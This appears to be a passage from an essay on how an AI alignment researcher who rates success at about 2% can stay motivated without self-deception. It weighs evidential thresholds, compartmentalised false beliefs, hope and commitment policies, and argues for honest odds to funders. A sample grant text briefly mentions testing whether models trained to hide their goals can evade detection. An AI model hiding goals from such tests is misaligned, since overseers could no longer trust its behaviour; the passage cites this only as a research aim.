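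One proposal is that committing to a goal can raise a person's *evidential threshold*, the amount of evidence she needs before changing her mind about her prospects. For example, a PhD student might get a poor grade on a paper she worked hard on and then miss several deadlines. An impartial observer might conclude that she will probably fail, but she may reasonably wait for more evidence, because what has happened so far doesn't settle the question.

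This is possible only if the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, which philosophers dispute. Morton and Paul add that the evidence has to leave room for disagreement, and that delusional optimism doesn't become rational because it is useful. Someone in poverty, who can't afford to waste years on a goal, may do better with a lower threshold.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this makes it hard to connect someone's reasoning before she commits with her reasoning afterwards. Suppose a student would turn down a department's offer if she heard on Monday that most of its students drop out. If she accepts on Sunday and hears the same news on Monday, the higher threshold might justify staying. It seems odd that accepting the offer should change what she can infer about her chances from the dropout rate.

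Morton and Paul's account helps the researcher at 2% mainly because it says that commitment requires believing only that success is possible. She therefore doesn't have to raise her estimate to keep working. A higher threshold for revising her estimate would only stop her from cutting it to 0.5% after one disappointing paper. Unclear evidence might allow any estimate from 1% to 4%, but not 30%. She should also be slow to raise her estimate after one encouraging paper, or the policy will gradually make her too optimistic.

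Two further restrictions seem necessary. First, a researcher should be slow to leave alignment research but quick to drop a particular method, since the field can't get back time spent on a dead end. Second, when a funder or government asks for the odds, she should give the estimate an impartial observer would give. Her estimate may affect whether other people build something dangerous, whereas a novelist's stubborn belief in her book mostly affects her own life.

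### Keeping a false belief in a compartment

In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Nate Soares goes further than any of these philosophers, describing how he cultivated beliefs he knew were false or unjustified because they made him more productive. He thought it moderately likely that he could eventually understand any idea another person had understood. When a subject felt far beyond him, he entered a mental "compartment" in which he was completely certain of this. In another compartment, he believed his willpower never ran out. He advises readers to check such beliefs regularly against their real ones and to keep them inside their compartments.

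He later added a note disowning the essay. He now says people can get all the same benefits without making their beliefs less accurate.

The willpower example also shows how hard it is to know which beliefs are false. Soares was confident that willpower runs down with use, which was a popular theory in psychology, but Morton and Paul mention that a later attempt to replicate the effect in many laboratories cast doubt on it. The belief he treated as a useful fiction may have been closer to the truth than he thought.

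A researcher who puts the odds of success at 2% might use his technique by telling herself every morning that alignment will succeed, while still writing 2% in her grant applications. This would be fairly harmless if it only helped her start work, but the belief also bears on other decisions. If alignment is going to succeed, she has little reason to support a delay, spend a week checking a colleague's safety test or worry about a paper that finds a fault in her method. *Dark Side Epistemology* argues that anyone protecting a lie, including one they tell themselves, must eventually oppose every truth connected to it. That is an exaggeration for small, isolated lies, since a runner can tell herself that the next mile is the last one without losing track of where she is. But the danger grows with the number of decisions that depend on the belief, and a researcher's belief about whether alignment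 will work affects most of hers.

### Hope without a higher estimate

Hope may provide the same motivation more safely. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in a 1999 paper that hoping for something involves wanting it, thinking it neither impossible nor certain, and spending some time imagining it. On this account, people can hope for something however unlikely they think it is, as long as they think it possible. Bovens valued hope partly because imagining an outcome is pleasant in itself, and partly because hope can make people less afraid of taking risks and help them notice new things worth pursuing.

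A researcher can therefore hope that alignment succeeds while believing the chance is 2%. Ladish, for example, says he keeps the grim probabilities in mind, but that thinking about how good the future could be helps him get up in the morning. A later defence of hope argues, in explicit contrast to Marušić, that people facing a difficult goal have special reasons to hope they will reach it, but not to believe they will against the evidence.

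Hope can still distort judgement, because an outcome imagined in detail can start to seem more likely. A researcher can guard against this by writing down her estimate of the odds before she imagines success, then comparing it with a new estimate a month later. She also can't decide what to do from hope alone, since someone can hope to win the lottery without having any reason to buy a second ticket.

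### Committing to a policy

Belief, hope and commitment are distinct. The researcher's belief is her estimate that success is 2% likely, and only evidence should change it. Her hope is what she wants and spends time imagining. Her commitment is a policy for what she will do, such as researching hidden goals for three years and reviewing the decision every January.

Reconsidering her career less often gives a researcher fewer chances to quit over a passing mood, without changing her estimate of the odds of success. Suppose she reconsiders every month, and each time there is a 5% chance that she quits because of a bad week. Her chance of lasting three years is 0.95^36, or about 16%. If she reconsiders once a year with the same 5% chance, it is 0.95^3, or about 86%.

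Morton and Paul warn against refusing to reconsider a plan, because quitting is often right. The policy therefore needs regular reviews and some events that trigger an early one. For the researcher, those events could include a convincing proof that her method can't work, a much better opening elsewhere or signs that developers are using her results to justify a dangerous release.

Remmelt Ellen's objection is more basic. He writes that the field can't rely on its determination to align AI and should never give up accurate beliefs for the sake of usefulness. He asks how testing one possibly safe design after another differs from what the inventors of perpetual motion machines did for centuries. In 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to put all of mathematics on secure foundations, declared, "We must know. We will know!" Kurt Gödel had just shown that this programme couldn't succeed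 in the form Hilbert wanted.

Ellen is right that determination is no evidence that a problem has a solution. But Hilbert's effort wasn't wasted, because Gödel found his theorem by working on questions Hilbert had asked. Hilbert would have avoided his mistake by resolving to find out whether the foundations he wanted were possible, without insisting that they were. An alignment researcher can likewise resolve to find out whether alignment is possible. Her annual review should include the best new arguments that the problem is unsolvable, and she should decide beforehand what kind of result would make her switch to working to prevent superintelligence from being built.

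### Stating low odds to colleagues and funders

Honesty about low odds matters for practical reasons too. Yudkowsky argues that if well-meaning people lie about how much hope there is, nobody can use their words as evidence, and they will struggle to coordinate if a real opportunity appears. A researcher could follow these steps:

1. **Define the event.** She should say what counts as success, by when, and whether she is assuming that developers build superintelligence.
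2. **Give a number and a range.** A figure of 2% isn't zero, and "hopeless" could mean 2% or 0.002%. She should mention if informed colleagues would give very different figures.
3. **Separate the project from the field.** The funder needs the chance that the project produces its intended result and an estimate of how much that result would help.
4. **List the assumptions.** Each should have a probability, and she should multiply them together, allowing for any that tend to hold at the same time.
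5. **Promise only what is up to her.** D'Cruz and Kalef, in *Promising to Try*, argue that responsible people promise to try, not to succeed, when they know there is a significant chance of failure. They admit that such promises sometimes deserve suspicion. If a friend will only promise to try to meet your train at five, you may not know whether to book a taxi. The researcher should therefore say exactly what trying will involve.
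6. **Say what would change the plan.** She should name the results that would make her stop and the date when she will report them.
7. **Tell everyone the same thing.** She can explain the estimate differently to a student and a minister, but the number shouldn't depend on who is paying.

A grant application might say: "I think there is about a 2% chance that anyone aligns superintelligence before somebody builds it, though colleagues I respect give estimates from 0.5% to 40%. This project has about a 30% chance of producing a test that finds hidden goals in current models. If it does, I think the test has a 20% chance of working on much more capable models, so the chance of a test that works where we most need it is about 6%. I will work on the project for two years, but I will stop after one if models we have trained to hide their goals can still pass the test. I will publish the results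 even if the method fails."

If a funder asks why anyone should pay for work in a field with a 2% chance of success, the researcher's answer should include her best estimate of how much the project would add to that chance, even if it is only a few millionths.
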